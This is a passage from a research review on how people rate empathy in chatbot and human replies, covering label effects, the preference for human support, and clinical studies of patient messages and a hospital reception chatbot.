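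Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median over the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Between experts and crowdworkers, it was 0.33 in the paper's results but 0.20 in its discussion. The 0.20 seems to be a mistake, because the values listed in the paper have a median of 0.33.

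Agreement depended heavily on the question:

| Question about the reply | Between experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it express warmth, compassion or concern? | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Does it show understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Would it make the person feel cared for? | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

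Crowdworkers recognised expressed warmth well, although those who answered that question had received up to an hour's training. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts little more often than by chance on whether a reply showed understanding or would make someone feel cared for. These broader questions are closer to the single question used in most chatbot studies.

The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's feelings, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

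Such generosity matters less when the aim is to compare two authors. Weighted kappa falls if one judge always gives a point more than another, but a point added to both the chatbot's and the physician's replies leaves the gap unchanged. Lay people aren't always more generous than professionals either. The 45 cancer patients surveyed by Chen and colleagues in 2025 gave lower ratings than physicians had given the same replies:

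| Raters | Claude's replies | Physicians' replies | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 3.35 | 2.01 | 1.34 |
| Physicians | 3.51 | 2.24 | 1.27 |

The patients and physicians agreed only moderately about individual replies but found almost the same average lead. The researchers had planned to survey 200 patients but stopped early because the gap was already significant. Stopping early for this reason can exaggerate an effect.

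Even the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study had trouble separating related qualities. In one scheme, their ratings of whether a reply showed understanding, was relevant and was fluent overlapped so much that each was at least 90% predictable from the other two. In another scheme, eight of the nine qualities, which included making someone feel understood, validated, accepted and seen, were each predictable to that degree from the others. Lack of training therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap in Ruben and colleagues' ratings.

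Experts' ratings may be no closer to recipients' ratings than crowdworkers' are. In one set of conversations, the people who described their problems also rated the replies they received. Across six questions, median agreement with these recipients was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a recipient's view of a written reply and a third party's. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may simply share a habit of giving polite, high marks. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat expert ratings as a measure of what recipients feel.

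It also limits what the language models' good results mean. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than lay people. "Better" means agreeing more closely with three particular experts, who all co-wrote the paper. The models also received written guidance on empathic communication and three examples scored by experts for each set of conversations, while the crowdworkers had little or no training. People had written all the supportive replies, so the study didn't test whether a language model judges another model's writing fairly.

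A later experiment found more agreement between lay people's judgements and expert criteria. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised supporting a chatbot that played someone in trouble, so the supporters were again all human. A language model scored their messages on six criteria from communication research, such as validating emotions and not giving unsolicited advice. When independent raters then chose the more empathic of two conversations, they tended to prefer the one with the higher score. Choosing between two conversations is easier than putting a number on one, and the result doesn't depend on how generous the rater is.

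## Emotional support labelled as human or AI

Most raters in the studies so far judged replies written to someone else. People who get a reply to their own problem may care more about who wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). They asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with, and later gave each of them a reply.

### Text and label varied separately

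The 501 participants, recruited online, described their situations aloud. For about half of them, another online participant wrote a reply meant to make them feel understood. Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote the replies for the rest, and the researchers kept human and AI replies to about the same length. When the participants came back to read their replies, the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that Bing Chat had. As in the study by Ruben and colleagues, each label was true for some people and false for others.

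Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The average of these six ratings is the "feeling heard" score. This score measures how the recipient felt, whereas an empathy rating is a judgement of the reply.

The effects in the table come from a Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, which reproduces the analysis with data from 455 participants. The last column adds the two effects to estimate the AI's lead if every reply were labelled correctly.

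| Rating (1 to 7) | Effect of AI text | Effect of AI label | AI's lead under true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Bing Chat's text made people feel more heard, but labelling a reply as Bing Chat's reduced that feeling by about as much. In a press release from USC (2024), Wakslak said that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". The two effects can reasonably be added because the label mattered about equally for both kinds of text (P = 0.94 for a difference). Ovsyannikova and colleagues also say that the truthfully labelled replies in this study made people feel equally heard. However, with about 114 people in each group, the margin of error on that comparison is roughly a third of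 a point either way, so the human or AI replies could still have a modest advantage.

The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy the least and ratings of connection the most. Recipients can check whether a reply sums up their situation correctly without knowing who wrote it, but it is harder to feel connected to a responder without some idea of who or what it is. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, by contrast, the label changed five rather different ratings by similar amounts.

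Bing Chat and the human responders also estimated how strongly each participant felt six emotions. USC reports that the AI was better at this. The difference was small for happiness, where the AI's estimates missed the participants' own ratings by an average of 0.86 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.00 for the humans'. Bing Chat's replies were fairly uniform. Of the first seven printed in full on the course page, five tell the person that they "deserve" something, such as happiness or respect. Each participant read only one reply, so they couldn't have noticed the repetition.

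### Who minds the label

People who thought well of Bing Chat were less affected by the AI label. Participants rated their attitude to it on a scale from −3 to 3. According to the course's regression, the label reduced feeling heard by 0.90 points among people with a neutral attitude, by 0.49 among those at 1, and by almost nothing among those at 2. Wakslak wondered whether the penalty might therefore fade as people get used to AI.

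Participants' earlier attitudes might have affected their ratings, but these data are weak evidence that they did. The data file lists the attitude questions after the ratings, which suggests that participants answered them after reading their replies. Someone who had just felt understood by "Bing Chat" would probably report liking it more, while someone who believed a stranger had written the reply would have no such reason to change their opinion of it. This alone would produce the same pattern, even if earlier attitudes had no effect.

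The human responders were also untrained strangers. A friend or counsellor might have written better replies, which would have changed how much the text mattered relative to the label.

### The same AI's replies attributed to a person

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from Ruben and colleagues, used only AI-written replies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI answered people's accounts of emotional situations, and the researchers labelled its replies as coming from either an AI or a human.

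In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, while some believed that another participant was writing to them. All of them then read a reply from GPT-4, which the researchers had told to show understanding, shared feeling and care. Participants rated replies as more empathic when they were attributed to a human, with a standardized mean difference of 0.34.

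That figure comes from Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project that repeated the study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhao found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47, with average ratings of 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label. She recruited 348 people and excluded 76, most for failing an attention check. Yin and colleagues found a similar label effect of 0.49 for feeling heard.

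Rubin and colleagues found the effect with short and long replies, with different delays, over repeated exchanges and with different language models. The effect seems fairly robust for the models they used, but those models are now old.

The researchers randomly assigned the labels, and the same model wrote all the replies, so the label is the only systematic difference between the groups. If they had used human-written replies for the group that saw the human label, they could not have told whether the label or the writing raised the scores.

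Because GPT-4 wrote the replies under both labels, the studies can't show whether humans or AI write better ones. The high scores under the human label show what people would think of a stranger who wrote like GPT-4, which most strangers don't. In the study by Yin and colleagues, replies written by people scored 0.57 points lower for feeling heard than Bing Chat's.

### Understanding, sharing and caring

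Rubin and colleagues also tested whether the label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. They told the AI to write replies that emphasised either understanding the person's emotions, sharing them, or caring about the person's welfare. According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers works, people rated replies that showed understanding almost the same under either label, but rated replies that emphasised sharing or caring higher when they thought a human had written them.

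This makes sense if people take sentences like "My heart aches for you" as claims about the author, since many readers won't believe that claim from a chatbot. By contrast, whether "You are worried about money and about letting your sister down" is accurate doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Zhao's results show a similar but less clear pattern. In her replication, every reply contained all three kinds of empathy, and participants scored each kind separately. The label significantly affected the scores for sharing and caring but not for understanding (P = 0.078). That P value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and finding one effect significant and another non-significant doesn't prove that the two effects differ. Rubin and colleagues did not find this pattern in their first study but did in their next one.

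### Suspecting that an AI helped

Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) found that some participants who read a reply labelled "human" suspected, without prompting, that its author had used AI. An AI had in fact written the whole reply. The more AI help participants suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. The paper concludes that "simply knowing AI was involved reduces the emotional value of the response".

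The studies don't quite establish that suspecting AI lowers ratings, because the researchers measured participants' suspicion but did not experimentally vary it. Participants may have suspected AI because they found a reply bland. The couples study, in which readers gave lower marks to replies they thought ChatGPT had written, has the same problem. Zhao found a relation in the expected direction, but it was not significant, and her sample was small for this purpose.

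*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment that gives better evidence. Researchers attributed medical advice to a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. Readers rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the "AI" advice by 0.27 standard deviations. They gave advice labelled as from a human working with AI almost the same low rating as advice labelled as from an AI alone. The label had no effect on how comprehensible readers found the advice, so they weren't simply rating everything lower when AI was involved.

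Suspicion also affects the main result of Rubin and colleagues. If some people in the "human" group believed that an AI had helped, the two groups' beliefs differed less than the labels they were given. Being fully convinced that a person wrote the reply could therefore have an effect larger than 0.34.

### Whole conversations

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, published in *Communications Psychology* in 2026, tested conversations rather than single replies, which give people little time to form a relationship with the author. Some participants talked with an AI presented as a human, and others with a real person. Within each group, some made small talk and others had a more personal conversation. All reported how close they felt before and after.

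| Partner | Gain in closeness, small talk | Gain in closeness, personal talk |
|---|---|---|
| AI presented as human | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Human | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The AI did better in the personal conversations and slightly worse in small talk. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains in the personal conversations overlap (1.06 to 1.61 for the AI and 0.82 to 1.33 for humans), so these gains alone are weak evidence that the AI outdid people. According to the paper's full title, the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human".

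Not every study of conversation finds that the label matters. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally and psychologically whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI. Talking about one's feelings for that long may help in itself.

### Choosing a human

In all these studies, the researchers decided which label people saw, but outside the laboratory people usually choose whom to tell. Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human, and many chose to wait. Those who waited expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. People who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

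Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* says that participants were willing to wait "days or weeks" for a human reply. They presumably only said they would wait, which is easier than actually waiting for weeks with a problem. More revealingly, some participants chose to have a human read their story even though they would get no reply, so the quality of the writing can't have influenced their choice.

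In the first three experiments of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each one, they picked a card deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it. The labels were always accurate. All the situations in the first two experiments were painful, while half of those in the third were happy. The AI in the first two experiments was GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and the third experiment took its situations and replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

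In the fourth experiment, participants wrote about six events in their own lives, three good and three bad, and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. About eight hours later, the researchers began inviting them back to read up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and a different online participant wrote each human one.

| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy (1 to 7) | AI's lead in effort (1 to 5) |
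|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89* | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 students | The same five | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected lay writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 148 online | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

\* A combined score that also covers feeling comforted, cared for, validated and connected.

All these differences are statistically significant. AI replies also made people feel more heard, by 0.84, 0.21 and 0.26 points in the last three experiments. Wenger and colleagues call the combination of choices and ratings the "AI empathy choice paradox".

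The preference for humans is real but mild. In the second experiment, 69% of the students chose the human deck more often than the AI deck, 16% chose the AI deck more often, and 14% chose both equally. Most students apparently tried both decks and leaned slightly towards the human one, rather than splitting into a large group that prefers humans and a small one that prefers AI. If every student had made each of the 20 choices by tossing a coin weighted to land on "human" 57.8% of the time, the expected shares would be 69%, 17% and 14%, almost exactly the actual results. Choices in the fourth experiment, about people's own lives, were more consistent from one situation to the next.

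### Why the choices and ratings differ

The word "paradox" somewhat overstates the conflict, because participants chose a source before they saw the text and rated the text after reading it. Someone who wants a person to know about a bad day can choose a human and still find the chatbot's message nicer. The people in the study by Rubin and colleagues who only wanted someone to read what they wrote had a similar reason. Wenger and colleagues also found that AI replies did not reliably score higher than high-quality human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the responder.

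Participants rated only replies from the source they had picked, so nobody received an AI reply without asking for one. In the fourth experiment, this means the ratings of AI replies come from experiences that people were happy to take to an AI, while the ratings of human replies come from other experiences. If people took easier problems to the AI, its replies might have scored higher for that reason. This could also help explain why AI replies scored higher here but not in the study by Yin and colleagues, where people did not choose the source. The newer model may also have contributed.

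Poor human writing doesn't explain participants' choices between humans and AI. The human replies were better in the third experiment than in the first two, and the AI's lead in empathy fell from more than 0.8 points to 0.18. Participants also chose humans slightly more often. This is consistent with people noticing the quality of the replies, but even the weaker human replies in the first two experiments didn't lead most participants to choose the AI.

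Perhaps people choose humans because they value the effort a human makes, an idea that Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, has developed. Wenger and colleagues found partial support for it. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort also seemed more empathic, especially when a human had written them. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies.

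But participants credited the AI with more effort than the humans in all four experiments. If they wanted effort and thought the AI made more of it, they should have chosen the AI. They may instead have been rating how much work the reply would have taken a person. Or they may have given good replies high marks on everything, as raters in other studies seem to have done. In either case, the effort ratings are weak evidence of whether people think a chatbot actually tries.

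A more general dislike of relying on AI could produce the same choices. Earlier studies found that people are reluctant to take advice from AI on social issues, relationships and moral dilemmas, and Wenger and colleagues accept that their result may be part of this wider reluctance. To test this, they would have to offer people the same two decks for something unemotional, such as recipes.

### Where the studies agree

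*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry (2026), identifies the same three findings in the wider literature. People rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, rate a text lower when they think an AI wrote it, and still prefer to get empathy from humans. The review is a useful guide to the field but not an independent check, since all four reviewers had co-written at least one of the studies described here.

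The studies differ more on which effect is larger. When raters knew who had written each reply, the AI kept a clear lead over Reddit physicians and crisis-line volunteers. It had a small lead in the fourth experiment by Wenger and colleagues and none in the study by Yin and colleagues. The outcome depends on how well the humans write, and probably also on whether the reader is the one who needs support.

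People use chatbots for emotional support even if they prefer a human when both are available. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys suggesting that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental-health advice. In the same article, Ong notes that he can text an AI at two in the morning, but warns that its validating language could do harm in the wrong context, such as when someone is considering suicide. Ratings of how heard people feel would not show this harm.

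### When people would rather tell an AI

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* that AI has an advantage after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark, because a human reader can disapprove as well as care. In a pilot study, 199 people rated their expectations of humans and AI systems on a scale from 1 to 7. They expected much more empathy from humans (6.41 against 2.69), but also a much greater capacity for negative judgment (6.20 against 3.76).

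In the first experiment, 600 people imagined that a traffic jam had made them late for work and heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They wrote about how this felt, then listened to a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but the researchers attributed it to a coworker for some participants and to an AI system for others.

| Rating after the message (1 to 5) | "AI system" | "Coworker" |
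|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged by the supporter | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| Negative feelings | 2.80 | 3.06 |
| Anxiety | 3.19 | 3.73 |
| Stress | 2.97 | 3.39 |

People who thought the message came from an AI were less afraid of being judged and less distressed. A second experiment with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline. Participants feared the stranger's judgment about as much as the coworker's (3.12 and 3.21) but feared the AI's less (2.80). So having to face the same person at work the next day doesn't fully explain the difference.

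Rubin and colleagues found the opposite for negative feelings, since their participants felt worse when they attributed the reply to an AI. Both results may be right, because a person who has just been told off has reason to worry about looking foolish, whereas participants in the other studies were describing emotional experiences of many kinds. Raveendhran and Foulk also asked how distressed people felt after the whole episode, not how they rated the reply. Someone can find a message less caring because it came from an AI and still be relieved that no one is judging them.

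Both of these experiments took place in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when few people had told a chatbot about their day. Neither included a group that received no support, so they can't show that the AI's message made anyone feel better, only that people felt less bad after it than after the same message from a human. In a third experiment, in the summer of 2023, 448 people described a real unpleasant encounter to a human or an AI and got a reply in real time. Those who talked to the AI were again less afraid of judgment and reported better well-being, but the replies differed in wording as well as source.

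In the last three experiments, AI supporters exceeded people's expectations of empathy by more than human supporters did, and this made the support seem more effective. But an AI can score higher on this measure without showing more empathy than a human, because people expect less from it. Given the expectations in the pilot study, a supporter rated 5 out of 7 for empathy would exceed expectations if labelled as AI but fall short of them if labelled as human.

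Low expectations might also explain some of the gap that Wenger and colleagues found, if people avoided the AI because they expected little from it and were then impressed by its replies. But participants in their first three experiments read a reply after every choice, so they had 16 or 20 chances to revise a low opinion of the AI, and on average they still preferred the human deck.

Raveendhran and Foulk caution that they tested only minor troubles, remote support from people not close to the participant, and feelings immediately afterwards. Some people report similar relief in more serious situations. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man who had told ChatGPT about his father's death said he opened up more because "I didn't feel I was being a burden". He also said it didn't feel as if a real human was behind the messages. He had already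 decided to talk to a chatbot, so his account can't show how someone who wanted to talk to a person would have felt.

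## Patient messages and consultations in clinical care

Howcroft and colleagues calculated a pooled lead for chatbots of 0.87 standard deviations. This lead comes mostly from comparisons with professionals who were answering strangers. Clinicians who know the patient may reply more warmly, as perhaps happened in one of the dermatology studies, but they also have many other messages to answer. Comparisons from working clinics and hospitals still mostly favour the chatbot's wording, though researchers counted quite different things as empathy. These comparisons used chatbot models from 2023 and early 2024.

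### Drafts for a clinic's own inbox

Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, used real messages from patients of New York University's internal medicine clinics. Epic, which makes the clinics' record software, had connected GPT-4 to the message system. GPT-4 drafted a reply to each message from a standard prompt, which could include details such as recent test results or the patient's medication list. Staff could not yet see the drafts, so the researchers could compare them with the replies that physicians, nurses and front-desk staff had sent.

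The researchers emailed 1,189 addresses to find raters, and sixteen primary care physicians volunteered. They made 344 blind evaluations, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 for its information and its communication style. GPT-4's drafts averaged 3.70 for style and the staff's replies averaged 3.38, a significant difference. The scores for information were nearly equal, at 3.53 and 3.41.

When raters in the second of two surveys judged a reply usable, meaning a better start than a blank page, they ticked their reasons on a list that included "empathetic". They ticked it for 32 of 86 usable drafts by GPT-4 (37.2%) and 13 of 79 usable replies by staff (16.5%). Nobody rated empathy on a scale, and a kind reply that was not usable as a draft could not count as empathetic.

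The standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.48 that Howcroft and colleagues list for internal medicine also seems to come from these percentages. As proportions, they differ by 0.207, and yes-or-no answers with shares like these have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.48. If the SMD was calculated this way, the meta-analysis averages shares of yes answers together with ratings on scales as if they were the same kind of measurement.

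The sixteen physicians hardly agreed with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, they scored 0.094 for communication style and 0.012 for whether a reply was usable. The lead in style remained after the researchers allowed for differences between raters, so it is probably real for this group. But only 1.3% of the physicians on the list volunteered, so it is doubtful that the group represents the others.

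GPT-4's drafts averaged 90.5 words and the staff's replies 65.4, a much smaller gap than on Reddit, where ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the physicians. Small and colleagues report that the difference in length was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), but their averages and standard deviations imply a far smaller P value, so one of the figures may be wrong. The drafts were also harder to read, with a US school grade of 8.1 against 6.5 for the staff's replies on a formula based on word and sentence length. Physicians may not notice the difference, but a patient who reads poorly or is still learning English might, and no patients rated the replies.

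When explaining low marks for style, raters objected to the tone of 18 of 40 staff replies but only 3 of 27 GPT-4 drafts. They called 13 of those drafts and 7 of the staff replies too long. They described some staff replies as unresponsive or even rude, and said that GPT-4 sometimes missed how urgent a message was. The humans' lower scores came from physicians' replies rather than those of nurses and other staff, perhaps because physicians answer the harder messages.

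Small and colleagues were surprised that staff had not used their knowledge of patients to write more empathetically than GPT-4. How they selected messages may partly explain this. They dropped about a third of the messages they reviewed (199 of 576) because raters would have needed outside information, such as a laboratory value, to judge the answer. The remaining messages made sense to a stranger, and these are the messages where knowing the patient helps least. Even with these messages, a rater could easily miss the significance of a reply's reference to something the patient had said earlier.

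The researchers suggest that GPT-4's drafts seemed empathetic because of their positive, subjective wording and words of partnership such as "together" and "us". The drafts were more positive and subjective, and so were the replies that raters marked as empathetic. The evidence on partnership words is much weaker, since GPT-4 and the staff did not differ significantly in how much they used them (P = 0.56).

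### Satisfaction with replies from the record

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, also used clinicians' replies to their own patients, in this case at Stanford. They generated answers to 59 clinical messages with GPT-4 and Stanford's own GPT system. Six clinicians rated these answers for quality and empathy, and the researchers chose the system and prompt with the best results. Thirty lay people then rated their satisfaction with the answers from that system and prompt and with the clinicians' replies.

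The AI's answers averaged 3.96 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.05 for the clinicians'. The AI's answers were also nearly six times as long, at 1,471 characters against 254. Longer replies from clinicians tended to satisfy readers more, but there was no clear relation between length and satisfaction for the AI's replies. This fits the researchers' suggestion that very short replies put people off and that, beyond a certain length, more text adds little.

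Kim and colleagues also warn that satisfaction may not match clinicians' ratings of empathy. Readers were most satisfied with the AI's answers about the heart, while clinicians rated its answers about hormones and diabetes most empathetic. The warning is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak because the satisfaction scores for the two specialties were 4.09 and 4.00, a difference well within the margin of error.

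### A chatbot at the hospital reception desk

Patients talked directly to a chatbot in a trial at a hospital in Shenzhen, which Wan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*. Patients who came to the reception desk with a question were randomly assigned to a nurse or to the chatbot, which nurses supervised. The chatbot was a version of GPT-3.5 with examples of good answers and information about the hospital. Patients spoke into a microphone and heard its answers aloud. When an answer seemed uncertain, an alert called a nurse to check and correct it.

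The analysis covers 2,164 queries, 1,080 with the supervised chatbot and 1,084 with nurses alone. The alert system's published accuracy implies that it alerted a nurse about 36 times (roughly 3% of the chatbot's queries), so most of what patients heard was the chatbot's own work. But the study didn't test a chatbot acting alone, because nurses could correct the answers most likely to go wrong.

A panel of clinicians and lay people scored written transcripts without knowing which group each conversation came from. Under the protocol, patients rated their satisfaction straight after the encounter, and they knew whether they had talked to a nurse or the chatbot.

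| Score (1 to 5) | Chatbot with nurses | Nurses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Completeness | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.18 | 4.23 |
| Safety | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| Ease of reading | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Satisfaction | 3.91 | 3.39 |

The differences in accuracy and safety were not significant. The empathy lead of 0.87 points is large, but the panel read transcripts, which put reception staff at a disadvantage. A nurse who smiles and points down the corridor while saying "second floor" is being friendly, but the transcript includes only the words.

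The scored examples suggest that the panel often rewarded politeness. When a patient asked where to have a blood test, a nurse answered, "In the laboratory on the second floor," and scored 2 for empathy. The chatbot gave the same location, mentioned signs and staff nearby, and ended with "Good luck with your blood test!" It scored 5 for empathy. Another patient wanted a vaccination. The nurse explained that the hospital didn't offer vaccinations and suggested a community hospital, scoring 4 for empathy and 5 for accuracy. The chatbot replied that it was an AI language model and could not vaccinate anyone, gave general advice and wished the patient good health. It scored 5 for empathy and 2 for accuracy.

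Before the trial, Wan and colleagues removed parts of the chatbot to see what each contributed. They compared the versions with nurses' recorded answers to 7,084 real queries.

| Source of answers | Factual accuracy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Full chatbot | 4.18 | 4.12 |
| Without information about the hospital | 1.98 | 4.12 |
| Also without fine-tuning (extra training on sample dialogues) | 1.92 | 4.10 |
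| Ordinary GPT-3.5 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| Nurses | 3.96 | 3.39 |

Without information about the hospital, the chatbot was mostly wrong about where things were, but its empathy score didn't change. Raters in this study could evidently separate empathy from accuracy, unlike many raters in other studies, who seem to have marked everything up or down together. The drawback is that a high empathy score didn't indicate whether the chatbot's directions were correct.

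Ordinary GPT-3.5 scored no higher for empathy than the nurses did. Only versions given the researchers' prompt scored higher, and the sample answers in that prompt end with phrases such as "I wish you all the best!" The higher scores are therefore hard to attribute to GPT-3.5 itself. A hospital could presumably give its nurses the same phrases to use.

In one printed failure, more serious than a wrong floor, a parent said that a child was wheezing and had suddenly complained of difficulty breathing. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department and offered to alert the staff there. The chatbot said it was very sorry to hear this, directed them to the children's department on the third floor and only then mentioned the emergency department. Its answer scored 1 out of 5 for safety.

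The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out two weaknesses of the trial. First, the alert missed six of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. Second, only 20 nurses took part, switching between the two groups every four hours, and the analysis apparently treated each conversation as independent. One curt nurse could lower the scores of dozens of conversations, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published P values suggest. A trial of AI support in Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, accounted for this by randomising the clinicians and treating each one's patients as a group.

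Patients in Shenzhen had to repeat a question in 3.2% of conversations with the chatbot and 14.4% of those with nurses. Negative emotion came up in 2.4% of the chatbot conversations and 7.8% of those with nurses. These results are more useful than the empathy scores because they concern what happened to the patients. More complete answers may explain the differences just as well as a kinder tone does.

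### Telling patients that AI was involved

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked the 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system to judge messages, and 1,455 took part in late 2023. Each read up to three invented exchanges, about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians then lightly edited. Some replies had a label attributing them to a human or an AI, which could be false, and others had no label.

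Regardless of the label, AI-written replies scored higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale, by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for the reader felt, the measure closest to perceived empathy. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. This effect did not detectably differ between AI-written and human-written replies, so AI replies would still lead by about 0.17 points in satisfaction if every reply were correctly labeled.

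Each topic had only one AI reply and one human reply, so the AI's lead is based on three pairs of texts, however many people read them. The small label effect is better supported because the wording stayed the same. Human labels and no label gave similar results, and Cavalier and colleagues suspect that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If that's right, a clinic that says nothing about AI benefits from a false belief. The researchers recommend disclosure anyway, arguing that patients have a right to know and lose little satisfaction.

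The seriousness of the topic didn't significantly change the label effect, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected people to mind AI less for a repeat prescription than for possible cancer. They also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI use, and a third put "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first. They attributed its popularity to its brevity, but people may have liked it because it names a doctor as the author.

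*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 participants in all. In both, readers rated medical advice as less empathetic and less reliable when it was credited to AI, or to a doctor using AI, than when it was credited to a doctor alone. ChatGPT had written all of the advice and a physician had edited and checked it, so only the label that credited both was accurate.

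The same three researchers later tested whether the penalty extends to doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The doctor averaged 4.00 out of 5 for empathy when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.80 when it mentioned AI for administration, 3.82 for diagnosis and 3.72 for treatment. The rating was lower even for administrative use, which might leave a doctor more time for patients.

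| Study | Comparison | Rating | Drop with AI label or mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | AI or human label | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 0.13 |
| Reis and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | AI or physician label | Empathy, 1 to 7 | about 0.3 (estimate) |
| Reis and colleagues, 2024, second experiment | AI or physician label | Empathy, 1 to 5 | about 0.2 or more (estimate) |
| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | Doctor uses AI or no mention | Empathy, 1 to 5 | 0.18 to 0.28 |

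The 2024 article reports effects of 0.27 standard deviations in the first experiment and at least 0.21 in the second. The estimates assume that ratings were about as spread out as in the 2025 study, which had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 on the five-point scale, with a proportionally wider spread on the seven-point scale. In every case the loss is a fraction of one step on the scale.

None of these people was waiting for an answer about their own health, but some real patients have been told when AI helped write their messages. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* describes a project at the University of Colorado's health system in which nine clinics used GPT-4 drafts and told patients that a computer had generated the content and a clinician had then edited it.

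### Consultations with actors and with patients

In a consultation, a doctor or chatbot can ask questions and respond to the answers. Google tested its research system AMIE by having actors play patients in typed consultations with AMIE and with physicians. The actors generally rated AMIE more highly, including for empathy. They were closer to being real recipients than people who read a stranger's messages, because the replies responded to what they had just typed. But they weren't ill and had no reason to fear the diagnosis. Typing also suits AMIE better than it suits physicians, who are used to seeing or at least hearing the patient.

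*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a later trial of PreA, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and medical history before an appointment and writes a report for the specialist. The trial involved 2,069 real patients and 111 specialists at two health centres. Some patients used PreA alone, some used it with help from staff, and others saw the specialist without using it.

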